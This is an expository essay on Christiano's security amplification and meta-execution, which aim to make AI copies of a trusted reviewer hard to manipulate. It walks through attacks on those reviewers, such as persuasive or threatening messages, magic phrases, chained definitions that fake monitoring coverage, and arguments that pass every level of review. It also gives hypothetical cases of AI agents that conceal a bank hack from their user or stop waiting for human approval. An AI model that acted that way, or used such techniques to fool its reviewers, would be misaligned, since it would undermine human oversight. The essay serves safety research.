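Attackers who can keep trying still succeed against today's language models, although developers have greatly increased the time and resources needed to find some attacks.

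### Trying the message on people

Once the laboratory's own testers have found a message that sways the copy, they can classify it directly by sending it to the researcher. Suppose the copy approves the message nine times in ten. The researcher would reject it every time if copying added the weakness, but only one time in ten if the copy inherited the weakness from her, so a rejection is ten times as likely with an added weakness. If she approves the message, the copy has probably imitated her correctly. The testers would still have to apply Christiano's test for legitimate persuasion, because the message may have persuaded her with a good argument.

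The trusted person can take this test only once per message. She also remembers earlier attempts, so she will grow more suspicious and resist messages that would otherwise have worked on her. This will make weaknesses the imitation copied from her look like weaknesses added by the copying. A search can also turn up thousands of messages, far too many for her to read alongside her work.

The testers can spare her some of this by first trying each message on a second, separately trained copy. If a message fails on the second copy, it probably exploits an accident of the first copy's training. A message that works on both is harder to interpret, because attacks on one model often work on another, and the two may share a flaw that no person has.

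Other reviewers could take the researcher's place, as participants did in the search-then-test studies. If the testers picked 30 of the messages at random, sent each to a different reviewer and swayed none of them, they could be about 95% confident that such a message has less than a 10% chance of swaying a reviewer, because $0.9^{30}\approx 4\%$. But the researcher may have weaknesses that her colleagues lack. For example, a message that brings up an accident she once failed to prevent could sway her and her copy but nobody else.

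The test also raises an ethical problem, because the testers would be looking for the words most likely to mislead or frighten a particular person. Asking for her consent would put her on guard, but she could agree in general terms to occasional tests hidden among her normal requests, unconnected to any real training run and fully explained afterwards. That might be acceptable for a misleading argument but would be much harder to justify for a threat against her family, so the laboratory may never learn whether some of the worst messages would work on her.

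The records are dangerous too. Hackenburg and colleagues had ethics approval and their participants' informed consent, but they published only a few example conversations, partly because transcripts labelled with how much each person's views had changed could help someone train a more persuasive AI. A file of messages that had worked on the researcher would be even more useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate her.

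### Which weaknesses security amplification can remove

If a message turns out to exploit a weakness added by the copying, the laboratory can add the researcher's own verdict on that message to the training data, and the next copy will probably judge it correctly. This doesn't work for an inherited weakness, because the message would fool the researcher too and her verdict would be wrong. Christiano intended security amplification for inherited weaknesses.

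He said explicitly that it would remove only the weaknesses that came from the person. A well-designed group of copies might also withstand some flaws specific to its members, but distilling the group's answers into a new model can add flaws that the group did not have. Suppose that inherited bad inputs start at one in a billion and each round makes them a thousand times rarer, while each distillation turns one ordinary message in a million into a bad input. After three rounds, inherited bad inputs are down to one in $10^{18}$, but the engineer still needs only about a million tries to find an added one.

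Christiano therefore hoped, at most, that repeated rounds would produce a model as secure as the method used to train it. He treated the security of the training method as a separate problem. In his replies to Yudkowsky, he said he had become more optimistic about verification, which means looking for proof that a model won't behave badly, and transparency, which means trying to understand its inner workings.

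## How security amplification is meant to make bad inputs harder to find

In 2016, Christiano described the problem of security amplification as using many runs of a policy A, such as the copy of the researcher, to build a second policy, A⁺, whose bad inputs are significantly harder to find. A⁺ may be much slower than A. If the copy answers in a second, A⁺ could take a day.

Christiano thought it more useful to measure security by how much work it takes to find a bad input than by the share of random inputs that are bad. A laboratory can tolerate bad inputs that nobody will ever come across.

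Security amplification has to protect the copies from bad inputs that none of them would recognise, because it must help copies no cleverer than the researcher, within a reasonable time, against attackers who may be cleverer than she is. Christiano therefore did not count the obvious approach, which is to have the copies discover their own weaknesses and correct for them. For example, a group that worked for long enough might notice that sombre paragraphs about past accidents win its approval too easily.

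### Chance failures and consistent failures

Christiano distinguished this problem from reliability amplification, which reduces failures that happen by chance. Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of acting recklessly on any request. If the laboratory builds a group that works only when all 100 copies do their jobs, the chance that at least one fails is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Large groups therefore need some way to catch these failures.

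For a simple yes or no, the laboratory can put the question to 11 copies and take the majority verdict. If the copies fail independently, the majority fails only when at least six of them do, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}(0.01)^j(0.99)^{11-j}\approx 4.4\times10^{-10},$$

or less than one in two billion. But if the engineer finds a message that sways each copy 99% of the time, the same sum gives the chance that the majority resists it.

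| Chance that the message sways one copy | Chance that it sways a majority of 11 |
|---|---|
| 1% | Less than one in two billion |
| 30% | 8% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 99% | All but certain |

Voting makes a failure rarer if it happens less than half the time, but more common if it happens more often than that. A second vote among 11 such groups would cut the 8% in the table to less than one in 10,000. Security amplification can therefore concentrate on messages that sway a copy more than half the time.

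Voting is harder when a question has many good answers. Christiano suggested that three copies discuss the task, propose one action each and then vote for every proposal they approve of. If each copy has a 1% chance of turning against the group, two or more will do so about three times in 10,000, and the scheme fails. About 3% of the time, exactly one copy turns against the group. If the group then picked a proposal at random, the bad one would win a third of the time, and the failure rate would be back at 1%. The scheme helps only if the two good copies can recognise each other's proposals as good.

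Long projects add another difficulty because each copy may have a different plan in mind. If the group follows one copy's plan for a while and that copy then fails, the other two may be unable to continue it. Christiano proposed that the copies agree on a shared record of the plan that any of them could work from.

### From the person to a more secure model

Security amplification runs in a loop.

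1. The laboratory trains a copy of the researcher, which inherits her bad inputs.
2. It arranges many runs of the copy into a group that divides up each input, so that an attacker has less control over what any one run sees.
3. It distils the group's answers into a single fast model, which should inherit fewer of her bad inputs.
4. It puts this model in the copy's place and goes back to step 2.

Distillation limits the number of runs needed to answer each question. If every group contained 1,000 runs and the laboratory never distilled, the second round would need 1,000 groups, or a million runs, for each question. The fifth round would need $10^{15}$ runs. With distillation, each round needs only 1,000 runs of the latest model per question.

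The loop has the same structure as the amplification scheme that Christiano and colleagues tested on toy problems, but the model only has to lose the researcher's particular weaknesses, not become smarter. Christiano expected the same arrangement of copies to make the model both smarter and more secure, but he thought reliability would probably need a separate mechanism, such as voting. He still treated security as distinct from the wider aim because either might be achievable without the other.

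### Why each round has to multiply the difficulty

Suppose an attacker needs $10^8$ tries to find a bad input for the first copy, and the laboratory wants to raise this to $10^{20}$. If each round doubles the number of tries, the laboratory needs

$$\log_2\frac{10^{20}}{10^8}\approx 40$$

rounds. If each round only adds another $10^8$ tries, it needs about $10^{12}$ rounds. At one round a day, the first process would take less than six weeks and the second over two billion years.

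Difficulty has no single measure, however. A new arrangement of copies might make random search a thousand times harder without slowing down someone who uses gradients. Christiano asked only that some notion of difficulty increase significantly, which is enough to show that progress is possible. To protect a real reviewer, the laboratory would need to increase the difficulty of every kind of search its likely attackers could carry out, because they would choose whichever one was still easy.

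The method also needs a person who is already hard to exploit. Suppose the group asks 1,000 subquestions to review one proposal. If one ordinary question in 1,000 sways a copy, about 63% of reviews will include at least one such question, even when nobody is attacking. If the rate is one in $10^8$, only about one review in 100,000 will. Christiano thought people met this condition. He felt fairly safe assuming that $10^8$ random questions to a careful person would not include an attack, but he did not feel safe assuming the same of $10^{30}$ questions.

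### Measuring how complex a query is

Christiano later proposed an argument that dividing up the work could make attacks harder. It depends on a measure of how complex a query is, where a query is anything someone can ask through a text channel.

He imagined being asked to pick a query at random, by any method that was not actively malicious. He might type a random string, ask about an event in his life, or split all possible questions into categories and flip a coin to choose between them. Half of the time, he would first pick another query at random, imagine answering it, and then pick one of the questions that came up along the way. Write $\mu(Q)$ for the probability that this process produces the query $Q$. The complexity of $Q$ is

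$$k(Q)=-\log_2\mu(Q).$$

A query $Q$ that comes up about once in a million draws from $\mu$ has a complexity $k(Q)$ of about 20 bits. Selection pressure is measured in the same unit, since it takes about $2^{k(Q)}$ draws to get $Q$. If an attacker sends a mixture of queries with probabilities $\eta(Q)$, the complexity of the mixture is the maximum of $\log_2(\eta(Q)/\mu(Q))$ over all queries, just as the earlier bound capped the increase for each message.

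Let $k^A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy, and $k^0$ the complexity of the foundational queries, which are too simple to break down. Christiano hoped that $k^0$ is lower than $k^A$, which would make all the foundational queries safe. He also hoped that the copies can break every other query into simpler ones.

Suppose the simplest attack on a copy has a complexity of 27 bits, so that a random search needs about $10^8$ draws to find it. Any simpler query is safe by definition. If a group of copies splits this attack into subqueries below 27 bits, no copy receives anything that could sway it. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than 27 bits. The laboratory can then build a group out of such groups to raise the complexity of the simplest attack again.

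The size of the increase depends on how much simpler the subqueries are. If every subquery is at least $b$ bits simpler than the query it came from, then any query below $k^A+b$ leads only to subqueries below $k^A$. The simplest attack on the group, $k^{A^+}$, then satisfies

$$k^{A^+}\ge k^A+b.$$

Each extra bit doubles the number of random draws needed to find a bad input, so a fixed saving of $b$ bits per round multiplies the difficulty by $2^b$ each time, as the loop requires. A saving that shrank towards zero over successive rounds would not be enough, even if every subquery were strictly simpler than its parent.

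This argument also requires that the group behave well whenever all its members do, and that the copies have a way to break down a query that would sway any copy that read all of it.

### When a subquery is simpler than its parent

Suppose that answering any query involves $N$ subqueries, and let $Q_1, Q_2,\dots$ be all the parent queries that lead to a particular subquery $Q'$. Half of the time, the process behind $\mu$ picks a random query and then one of its subqueries. The chance that it reaches $Q'$ through the parent $Q_i$ is therefore $\tfrac12\times\mu(Q_i)\times\tfrac1N$. Adding up over all the parents gives

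$$\mu(Q')\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\mu(Q_i).$$

$Q'$ is simpler than its actual parent $Q$ if $\mu(Q')$ is greater than $\mu(Q)$. The inequality guarantees this whenever

$$\frac{\mu(Q)}{\sum_i\mu(Q_i)}<\frac{1}{2N}.$$

The left-hand side is the chance that someone who saw only the subquery would correctly guess its parent query. If $N$ is 16, this chance must be below 1 in 32 for every possible parent. Since $\log_2 32=5$, each subquery must omit about 5 bits of information about its parent.

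For example, a copy might ask whether a set of monitoring logs covers every hour of a test. If this question could have come from any of 100 equally likely proposals, each of which leads to 16 subqueries, it is at least $100/32\approx3.1$ times as probable as the proposal it came from, and so at least 1.6 bits simpler. If only ten proposals could have led to it, the bound allows the question to be up to 1.7 bits more complex than the proposal. If the copy quotes the whole proposal in its question, only one proposal could have led to it, and the question could be 5 bits more complex. This argument therefore doesn't show that a group is protected if its members forward suspicious messages to each other in full.

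If each round added 1.6 bits of difficulty, the number of tries the laboratory needs would rise from $10^8$ to $10^{20}$ in 25 rounds. Without distillation, this would require a tree 25 levels deep in which each question branches into 16, with about $10^{30}$ questions at the bottom.

Splitting a query into more subqueries makes the condition stricter. With 1,000 subqueries per query, the chance of guessing the parent has to be below 1 in 2,000, so each subquery must leave out about 11 bits. Christiano gave two reasons why the real situation might be better than the bound. First, if the incoming queries vary a lot, a subquery has more possible parents. Second, some subqueries are simple wherever they come from. Someone picking questions at random could easily ask what seven plus five is without thinking of the budget that led a copy to ask it.

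Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity was not the right one, and expected people to find a better one. He thought a good solution would probably need the links between questions and subquestions to form a small-set expander, a network in which any small group of points has most of its links to points outside the group. A few subquestions would then connect to a wide range of possible parent questions.

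A measure based on random draws is also a poor guide to how easily a guided search can find bad inputs. The string that Kwa and colleagues found by following gradients had a complexity of about 1,933 bits on a similar scale. Gradients might be harder to use against a large group of copies exchanging short messages, but distillation turns the group back into a single model, and anyone who steals its weights can use gradients to search it.

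### How well-behaved copies can form a badly behaved group

The argument assumes that a group of well-behaved copies will itself behave well. Christiano mostly equated good behaviour with corrigibility. A corrigible agent is honest, volunteers useful information, follows instructions and helps people notice and correct its mistakes, but those mistakes can still be serious. In a discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano considered an AI that secretly hacks into a bank because it has misjudged its user's morals. He counted this as incompetence, unless the AI kept the hack secret to stop the user from correcting it.

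Christiano saw two ways in which a group of corrigible copies might fail to be corrigible. In the first, the group selects for certain patterns as messages pass between its members. Suppose one answer in 1,000 at the bottom of the tree contains an alarming but mistaken claim. Each copy sends the findings that seem most important up to the next level. It passes on alarming claims 90% of the time and other findings 30% of the time. After five levels, the alarming claims make up

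$$\frac{0.001\times0.9^5}{0.001\times0.9^5+0.999\times0.3^5}\approx 20\%$$

of what reaches the top. Every copy has tried to help. Christiano worried that in a very large group, the patterns that survived might start to act like agents with aims of their own, steering the group's decisions towards some outcome and resisting correction.

Human organisations have similar problems, but Dai doubted that we can learn much about HCH from them. He argued that, in economic theory, many inefficiencies of firms and markets arise because people want different things, while copies of one person share the same values and cost almost nothing to add. A critic of HCH replied that start-ups of about 20 people who all seemed to want the same thing still had a lot of trouble coordinating. Another participant described housemates who shared goals and trusted each other completely, but didn't know how much each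 activity was worth to the others. Early in the pandemic, they spent hours a week negotiating what each of them could safely do. They solved the problem by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection that he or she picked up.

Dai was right that plentiful labour could solve some of these problems, since a group of copies can negotiate at length. But a larger group also makes the selection of catchy claims worse, because it produces more claims to select from.

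*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports simulations suggesting that conformity can also drive populations of individually aligned AI agents into stable misaligned states. Tests of single agents do not reveal these states. Copies of one researcher might be especially vulnerable to this pressure if she tends to defer to colleagues.

In Christiano's second mechanism, the copies combine harmless steps into a harmful plan. Suppose one copy asks, "What does the laboratory want?" and learns that it wants to finish its safety research as soon as possible. The copy then asks, "Which course of action would best achieve that?" The best plan on those terms might be to stop waiting for people to approve each experiment, which would weaken human control even though neither question was meant to.

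Christiano preferred to ask, "Given my best guess about what the laboratory wants, what should I do?" With this wording, the copy can see that it is working from a guess, so it has a reason to check with the laboratory first. It is also free to reject any step that would make it harder for people to intervene. But the copies will only choose such wordings if the researcher knows which kinds of question to avoid, and she might not be able to work that out from ordinary good sense. Christiano thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage it today, but he was counting on better theory. He was more hopeful about the first mechanism. He thought the laboratory could probably deal with it by applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups, though he found the subject complicated and confusing.

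Dividing up tasks has led to less ethical behaviour in experiments with today's models. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. Some teams acted as a consultancy proposing solutions to business problems, and others as a software company building products. The teams achieved the business goals more effectively but followed the ethical specifications less well. The transcripts suggest that agents working on narrow parts of a problem overlooked ethical constraints on the whole, and that aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones.

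*AI Organizations* doesn't test security amplification, because these teams were not copies of one person and nobody had set them up to resist attacks, but it does point to a conflict within the method. A subquery has to reveal little about its parent, and what it leaves out may include a reason for caution. The laboratory could attach the same general rule to every subquery, such as "never recommend reducing human oversight", which would reveal almost nothing about the parent. A warning that applies to only one proposal is harder to include because it narrows down where the subquery came from.

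An attacker could exploit the same conflict. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) cites experiments in which adversaries combined individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither could reliably complete alone. An engineer might similarly design a request in which each part looks harmless to the copy that handles it.

It is less clear how often good agents form bad groups. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that the group studies it reviews use different notions of alignment, and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. One study counts an agent as aligned if it sticks to its own default position, which has little to do with corrigibility. Some of the failures may therefore come from flaws the agents already had. The paper nevertheless concludes that alignment has to be established again at each level of organisation. In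 a loop of 25 rounds, the laboratory would have to do this 25 times.

### Gaps that more rounds do not close

Even if every group behaves well, the loop doesn't remove weaknesses that distillation adds, and a model may be too limited to learn a secure policy however good its training data is. More rounds also cannot protect the overseer from the model it is training. Each distillation relies on what Christiano called informed oversight, which means the overseer must understand enough of what the model is doing to judge it. If the model learns to exploit the overseer during one round, the laboratory will build the next group from copies of that model.

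Random testing also cannot show that the later rounds have worked, so the laboratory would have to base its confidence mainly on understanding how the group breaks queries down.

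## How meta-execution keeps any one copy from seeing the whole input

Security amplification needs a way to break down a request that would sway any copy that read all of it. Christiano proposed a method for this called meta-execution. The laboratory asks many copies of the researcher small questions about how to reach a verdict, such as what to look at next or what a single word means, rather than asking one copy for the verdict itself. It then combines their answers into a decision. Even if the engineer has a message that always sways the copy, no single copy will read it from beginning to end.

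### Messages, pointers and budgets

The basic unit is a message, a piece of text that can contain pointers. A pointer stands for another message or for a copy, much as a link stands for a web page. For example, a message might read "When did ⟨incident⟩ happen?", where ⟨incident⟩ is a pointer. A copy that receives this message knows it has to find a date but knows nothing about the incident until it follows the pointer. Messages can point to messages that point to others, so a tree of them can hold a text of any length.

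A copy at work on a message can do four things.

- Look: it follows a pointer and reads the text there, which may contain further pointers.
- Spawn: it creates a fresh copy and gets a pointer to it.
- Ask: it sends a question to a copy and sees the answer. The question can include any pointer that the sender holds, so a copy can pass on a text that it has never read.
- Reply: it answers the question it received, which ends its own work.

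The process always starts with a question of the form "What should an agent in state ⟨state⟩ do after receiving ⟨input⟩?" In the laboratory, the state would contain the rules for reviewers and the input would be the engineer's request. The first copy sees this question but none of the text in the state or the input.

When the first copy replies, the software still has to turn its message into an output. It asks what text the system should produce, then for the first character, then for the rest. To identify each character, it can ask yes-or-no questions about the character's code number, such as whether it is zero and whether it is odd, halving the number each time until it reaches zero. If a copy answers anything other than yes or no, the software asks again. This takes 15 answers for a capital letter and 105 for the word "APPROVE". The laboratory could avoid most of this work by having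 the system output a single yes or no.

The software then asks what state the system should be in afterwards, and stores the answer unchanged. This lets the system keep notes from one request to the next. But the notes might include a pointer to something the engineer wrote, which copies could follow while reviewing somebody else's proposal.

Each review has a budget, for example a billion operations. Looking at a message or asking a question uses one operation. A copy that asks a question must also give part of its remaining budget to the copy that answers, which can return what it doesn't use. A copy that runs out must reply immediately, but it can reply with an error message explaining why it needs more. Copies can't create budget, so the whole review stays within the original billion operations. If every copy divided its budget equally among ten helpers, the tree of copies would be about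 nine levels deep.

Meta-execution depends on the same copying and resetting that help the engineer. Both the copies and the messages they exchange are immutable, and Christiano doubted that any very different design would be as simple. Because messages never change, a copy only has to work out what to reply. If it could change a message that others were using, it would also have to know what they expected the message to contain.

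One critic thought this made the system's long-run behaviour hard to predict. Meta-execution is built from imitations of what a person does over a short time, and it leaves out how she would change over a longer one. A researcher who has read a hundred suspicious requests in a week has learned to expect more of them. Her copies start each small question without that experience, unless another copy mentions it.

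### One request from text to decision

Suppose the engineer writes, "Approve run 12 tonight. Monitoring covers every step." The copies might handle his request as follows.

| What one copy sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| "What should the reviewer in state ⟨rules⟩ do after receiving ⟨request⟩?" | Asks fresh copies what the sender wants and how he supports it |
| "What does the sender of ⟨request⟩ want?" and, after a look, "the text with list of words ⟨words⟩" | Has other copies group the words into sentences and work out what each sentence means |
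| The word "approve" | Answers questions about the word, such as whether it can ask for permission |
| "A request for permission to do ⟨action⟩ at ⟨time⟩" | Confirms that this is what the sender wants |
| "The claim that ⟨activity⟩ covers ⟨extent⟩" | Reports that the sender offers this claim as support |
| "Do ⟨rules⟩ allow ⟨action⟩ if ⟨claim⟩ is true?" | Finds the relevant rule and replies, "Yes, if someone has checked ⟨claim⟩" |
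| "Does ⟨request⟩ include evidence for ⟨claim⟩?" | Replies, "No" |
| The first question again, with the answers so far | Replies, "Reject, and ask for evidence of ⟨claim⟩" |

The researcher would probably have reached the same decision, but no copy has read the engineer's eight words in a row. The copies still have to look behind some pointers. A copy deciding whether a rule about monitoring applies must find out whether the claim is about monitoring, and every look gives the engineer some influence over what a copy sees.

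Copies that don't read raw fragments see what other copies have written. Christiano said that both the attacker and the copies shape this writing, since the attacker chooses the original text and the copies choose how to represent it, while trying not to create anything they would handle badly. He hoped that an attacker would have to do extra work to overcome the copies' choices.

Christiano described meta-execution as HCH combined with annotated functional programming, a style in which programs never alter existing data, and "a level of indirection". Donovan, a reader, asked what the indirection was for. He guessed that without it, the tree would start from a specific question, such as "Should run 12 go ahead tonight?", and suggested that the indirection mainly adds security while the other parts mainly add ability. That seems right for the top of the tree, where the first copy would otherwise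 read whatever the engineer wrote. Further down, the pointers protect the copies in the same way, and they are part of the functional programming, so the functional programming adds security too.

### A magic phrase

To see whether meta-execution could make attacks harder, Christiano considered how it would affect several imagined weaknesses. In the simplest case, a copy fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". In a harder case, merely thinking of the phrase is enough. If the letters appeared one at a time, a copy that had read "not playing so" might guess the rest and fail before seeing it. The copies don't know which phrase is dangerous, so they can't avoid it on purpose.

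Under meta-execution, one copy sees the word "not", another sees "playing" and a third sees "solitaire". Other copies build the meaning, for instance as the claim that ⟨person⟩ lacks ⟨property⟩, where the property is being engaged in ⟨activity⟩. The group can then work with the sentence even though no copy has read or imagined its full wording.

The engineer now has to create a situation in which the copies write the phrase themselves. They can make this difficult by varying their wording at random. Suppose he gets them to discuss someone who has given up card games, and they use the phrase in one review out of a thousand. If he can reset the system, he'll get a failure after about a thousand tries, but the same request probably won't work again. Meta-execution has turned a security failure into a reliability failure, which voting can remove. A majority vote among 11 independent reviews would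 go wrong only if the phrase turned up in six or more of them, and the chance of that is about $5\times10^{-16}$.

Christiano accepted that this defence can't help a copy that fails at a common phrase, such as "one more". Random wording also protects the copies only as far as the researcher's own wording varies. If she almost always describes the situation with the same three words, the copies will too. Large reviews give a harmful phrase more chances to appear. If the copies write a million sentences and each sentence has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the phrase, it will appear in 63% of reviews, so the laboratory would need to catch failures within each review as well as at the end. If the engineer can rewind the system partway through a review, he can also save the branch in which the phrase has just appeared and continue from there.

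Handling a thousand-page proposal word by word would be extremely slow, so Christiano proposed relying on repeated rounds. In one round, the copies break documents into sentences and read each sentence whole. After distillation, the next round can break sentences into words. A group can take more care over smaller pieces.

### An argument that convinces too well

Breaking a text into words doesn't protect anyone from a bad argument, because the group must eventually judge whether the argument holds. Christiano trusted that people, on the whole, become better informed by hearing each other's arguments. He was less sure about more intelligent systems, whose arguments might in some cases persuade a copy of almost anything.

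A copy can judge an argument by unpacking all of it and seeing whether it feels right, but this exposes the copy to whatever makes the argument too convincing. To avoid this, the copies would need a more abstract way to answer a question like "Does ⟨conclusion⟩ follow from ⟨premise 1⟩ and ⟨premise 2⟩?" They could ask what type of inference it is, how often inferences of that type go wrong, and whether anyone has checked the premises. Christiano believed that people could find procedures that were at least slightly more abstract than intuition and that they would trust more. He thought this was mainly a matter for experiment.

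If the engineer's argument gets past such a procedure, other copies can review a record of how it did so, with entries like "We concluded that ⟨c⟩ followed from ⟨a⟩ and ⟨b⟩". If the trick was hidden inside one step, a later round can break that step down further. The reviewers may also wrongly find the whole record convincing, so a second review can examine the first, and a third can examine the second.

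The engineer therefore needs an argument that convinces the copies and whose evaluation also looks sound to them at every level of review. If such an argument exists, more rounds of security amplification can't make an attack harder than finding that argument. Christiano recognised this possible obstruction, but he struggled to think of a plausible argument that had this property and was plainly wrong. He suspected that an argument that passed every level might be one that should convince the copies. He thought it much more likely that meta-execution would fail earlier, because the copies couldn't evaluate arguments abstractly at all.

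A common statistical mistake may be the example he lacked. Suppose the engineer argues that because an agent has completed 10,000 tasks without a serious incident, its incident rate must be below one in a million. The record only supports a rate below about three in 10,000. If the researcher believes that a long clean record proves a tiny risk, her copies will accept this step. A reviewing copy that reads "We inferred a very low rate from a long clean record" will accept it too. Pointers don't prevent this, because the mistake is in the general rule, not the details.

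This argument passes the fifth level of review as easily as the first, so the levels do not fail independently. If they did, and each caught nine bad arguments in ten, five levels would let through only one in 100,000. The argument may not count as manipulation under Christiano's test for legitimate persuasion, but the laboratory's principals would still reject the approval.

### A question that triggers a bad intuition

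Some judgements can't be broken down any further. A person with twenty seconds to answer a question may know her answer immediately and have no idea how she reached it. Most of these intuitions may be sound, but a few may be very unreliable. Christiano gave the example of someone who considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture, panics and says something irrational. An attacker would try to make the whole decision depend on such a question.

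Christiano suggested several ways for the surrounding group to protect itself. It can put many random variants of the question to different copies and look for patterns in their answers. It can examine an abstract description of the question for reasons to distrust an intuitive response. It can also treat a strong reaction as only one piece of evidence about the decision.

Variants work well against a weakness that depends on particular details. If only one variant in 20 provokes the bad reaction, a majority of 11 variants will do so about six times in a million. The engineer must find a question that provokes the same reaction however the copies rephrase it. If he does, the copies will vote unanimously for the mistake and the group will be more confident in it.

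Abstract descriptions may be more useful here. If his request threatens the researcher's family, any copy that reads the threat will be frightened, however it is worded. But a copy that reads only "⟨request⟩ contains a threat against the reviewer" can apply the laboratory's rule for threats without learning what he threatened to do. Another copy must first recognise the threat and report it honestly. If he spreads a veiled threat over several sentences, perhaps no copy will see enough of it to recognise it.

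Christiano argued that if an intuition survives all of these checks, it's not clear on what grounds anyone could call it a weakness, though he didn't think this settled the matter. His argument has the same gap as before, because sombre talk of past accidents might reassure the researcher whatever the wording or context, and her copies would then consistently agree on the wrong answer.

### Requests that work like programs

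Even if no request can sway any one copy, a request may still control what all the copies do together. In 2018, Christiano offered prizes for criticism of his plans and awarded \$3,000 for an objection of this kind by commenter Eric Langlois.

Langlois pointed out that meta-execution appears to be Turing complete, so copies following the right instructions could carry out any computation that a computer can. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The copies could keep the tape's contents behind one pointer and the current position behind another, and update both at each step. Even if some group of copies could do this, the laboratory's group might not do it for an engineer, but Langlois suspected that any group useful enough to answer general questions would, and that an attacker could then make it compute whatever he liked.

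He based this suspicion on the history of computer security, where systems often turn out to be Turing complete by accident. When chip and software makers began to stop computers from running code inserted by an attacker, researchers found that they could attack a program by chaining together short sequences of instructions already in its memory. The C standard library supplied enough of these sequences to perform any computation, on two very different types of processor. Similarly, each copy might do only what the researcher would do with a small question, while the engineer's text determines which questions come up and in what order.

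For example, the engineer might attach two definitions to his proposal: step zero of the run counts as monitored, and any later step counts as monitored if the step before it does. A copy checking whether step 40 is monitored looks up the second definition and asks about step 39. The next copy asks about step 38, and so on down to step zero. Every copy follows a definition correctly, and the group concludes that the entire run is monitored, although there may be no monitoring at all. The budget doesn't prevent this, since the whole chain uses about a hundred of its billion operations.

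William Saunders, who took part in the same discussion, added that the narrow view of each copy could make this kind of attack worse. The laboratory might have to accept that its system is Turing complete and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or rarely work. But the less each copy sees, the harder it is for the group to detect a harmful one. The researcher would notice at once that the two definitions make every run count as monitored, but a copy that sees only one definition and one step number has no reason to be suspicious. Meta-execution may therefore make the whole system less secure even while making each copy more secure.

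One reply is that a system able to run any program doesn't have to run the programs that strangers send it. The researcher could work through any computation with enough paper, but she doesn't obey every instruction that comes in the mail. Her copies could likewise treat a definition in a proposal as a fact about what the engineer wrote, and use only the laboratory's definitions to reach a verdict. This would defeat the attack above, but it's harder to apply as a general rule, because many honest proposals introduce terms and procedures that a reviewer must adopt to understand them.

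Filtering the requests beforehand is difficult for a related reason. Linux programs come with data specifying how to arrange them in memory, and this data alone can make the system perform arbitrary computation. No checker can decide in general whether such data is malicious, so checkers look for patterns from known attacks, which sophisticated attackers can avoid.

### Missing instructions and hidden mistakes

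The copies also need to know how to handle an argument safely in small pieces, and nobody has written reliable instructions for this. One critic argued that without a deep understanding of how philosophical reasoning works, no one could make a rigorous case that such a system would process unfamiliar arguments correctly.

It could be a set of instructions for people, or models of people, to follow, together with reasons to trust those instructions. The critic compared this to a detailed design for meta-execution. But ordinary language is vague and people have unknown weaknesses, so he found it hard to see what could justify confidence in the instructions. Or it could be a set of algorithms that reason in a formal language, with a safe way to translate ordinary arguments into that language. That seemed very far from anything people know how to build. The person he was debating had no good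 response, though the critic allowed that some unforeseen approach might work.

This standard is higher than the one the laboratory applied to the researcher, who has no such instructions either, but it's fair for a scheme that is supposed to be much more secure than she is. In the prize discussion, Christiano replied to a similar worry that the system can make many mistakes about what people want, as long as it treats its judgement as provisional and does nothing irreversible. A reviewer that rejects proposals when in doubt can also tolerate some mistakes, but it needs to recognise when it should be in doubt.

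Small pieces also make ordinary mistakes harder to correct. Another objection contrasted the copies with a programmer fixing translation software. She can sense that a translated sentence is wrong and trace the fault back through the functions that produced it, relying on her feel for the language at each stage. A copy that holds only pointers can't do this. If the group's summary turned "monitoring covers every step" into "every step covers up the monitoring", the researcher would spot the error immediately, but a copy comparing ⟨activity⟩ with ⟨extent⟩ might not.

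Christiano later added a note to his original proposal saying that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was now clear that meta-execution "on its own can't work". He gave no reasons. His *Universality and security amplification*, which still uses meta-execution to break questions down, describes two problems that could explain why. Well-behaved copies can form a badly behaved group, and people lose some skills, such as translation, when they see only small pieces. He did not connect either problem to the note, so this explanation is a guess.

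Interest in the scheme has since faded. One reader who searched the forum LessWrong for meta-execution and security amplification found only one passing reference in three years, and asked whether people now thought the problem was unimportant or too hard.

### Tests with people and with language models

Christiano pointed out that researchers could test some of these claims without advanced AI, because people can play the part of the copies. He suggested checking whether people evaluate arguments at least as well in abstract pieces as they do directly. His second suggestion, which would measure security directly, was to pick a simple idea and check whether people can reach decisions without ever encountering it, even if someone chooses the inputs to expose them to it.

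Christiano spent part of a summer trying out meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. This made him considerably more optimistic about his claims, although he was unsure whether the method was a practical way to automate programming. He also liked to ask sceptics to name tasks that seemed impossible to break down, and he rarely got stuck when suggesting how to do it. But his suggestions covered only the first few steps, leaving most of the work undone, and the full trees quickly became too large for him to write out.

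The research organisation Ought ran a more systematic test with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Saunders and his colleagues wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Their judgements exposed some of the arguments for false claims, because those arguments contained implausible steps. But people often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and the researchers considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

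Errors add up in such a scheme. If people judge each step correctly 90% of the time, they will judge all five steps of an argument correctly only 59% of the time. These were also short arguments about films, and the task would probably be harder with a hundred-page proposal from someone who had practised on the copies.

Ought later had more success with language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues wrote programs that divide a question about a scientific paper among many calls to a model, then repeatedly found the parts that failed and refined them. Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a medical trial reached 65%, up from 25% with a program that divided the task less. For questions about papers on language processing, accuracy rose from 38% to 69%. Breaking up a task can therefore improve the answers, at least when people tune the method to the task, but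 nobody in these experiments was trying to mislead the system.

Testers can also check whether the small questions at the bottom of the tree are safe for a person. *Universality and security amplification* estimates that someone who writes a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year. At that rate, ten people would need 50 years to write 100 million random questions. Christiano guessed that people who looked for attacks with a little care would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does, so the same ten people could do equivalent work in 18 days to five years. If they found no attacks, that would show only that attacks are hard for people to find, and the engineer may have a program that searches much faster.

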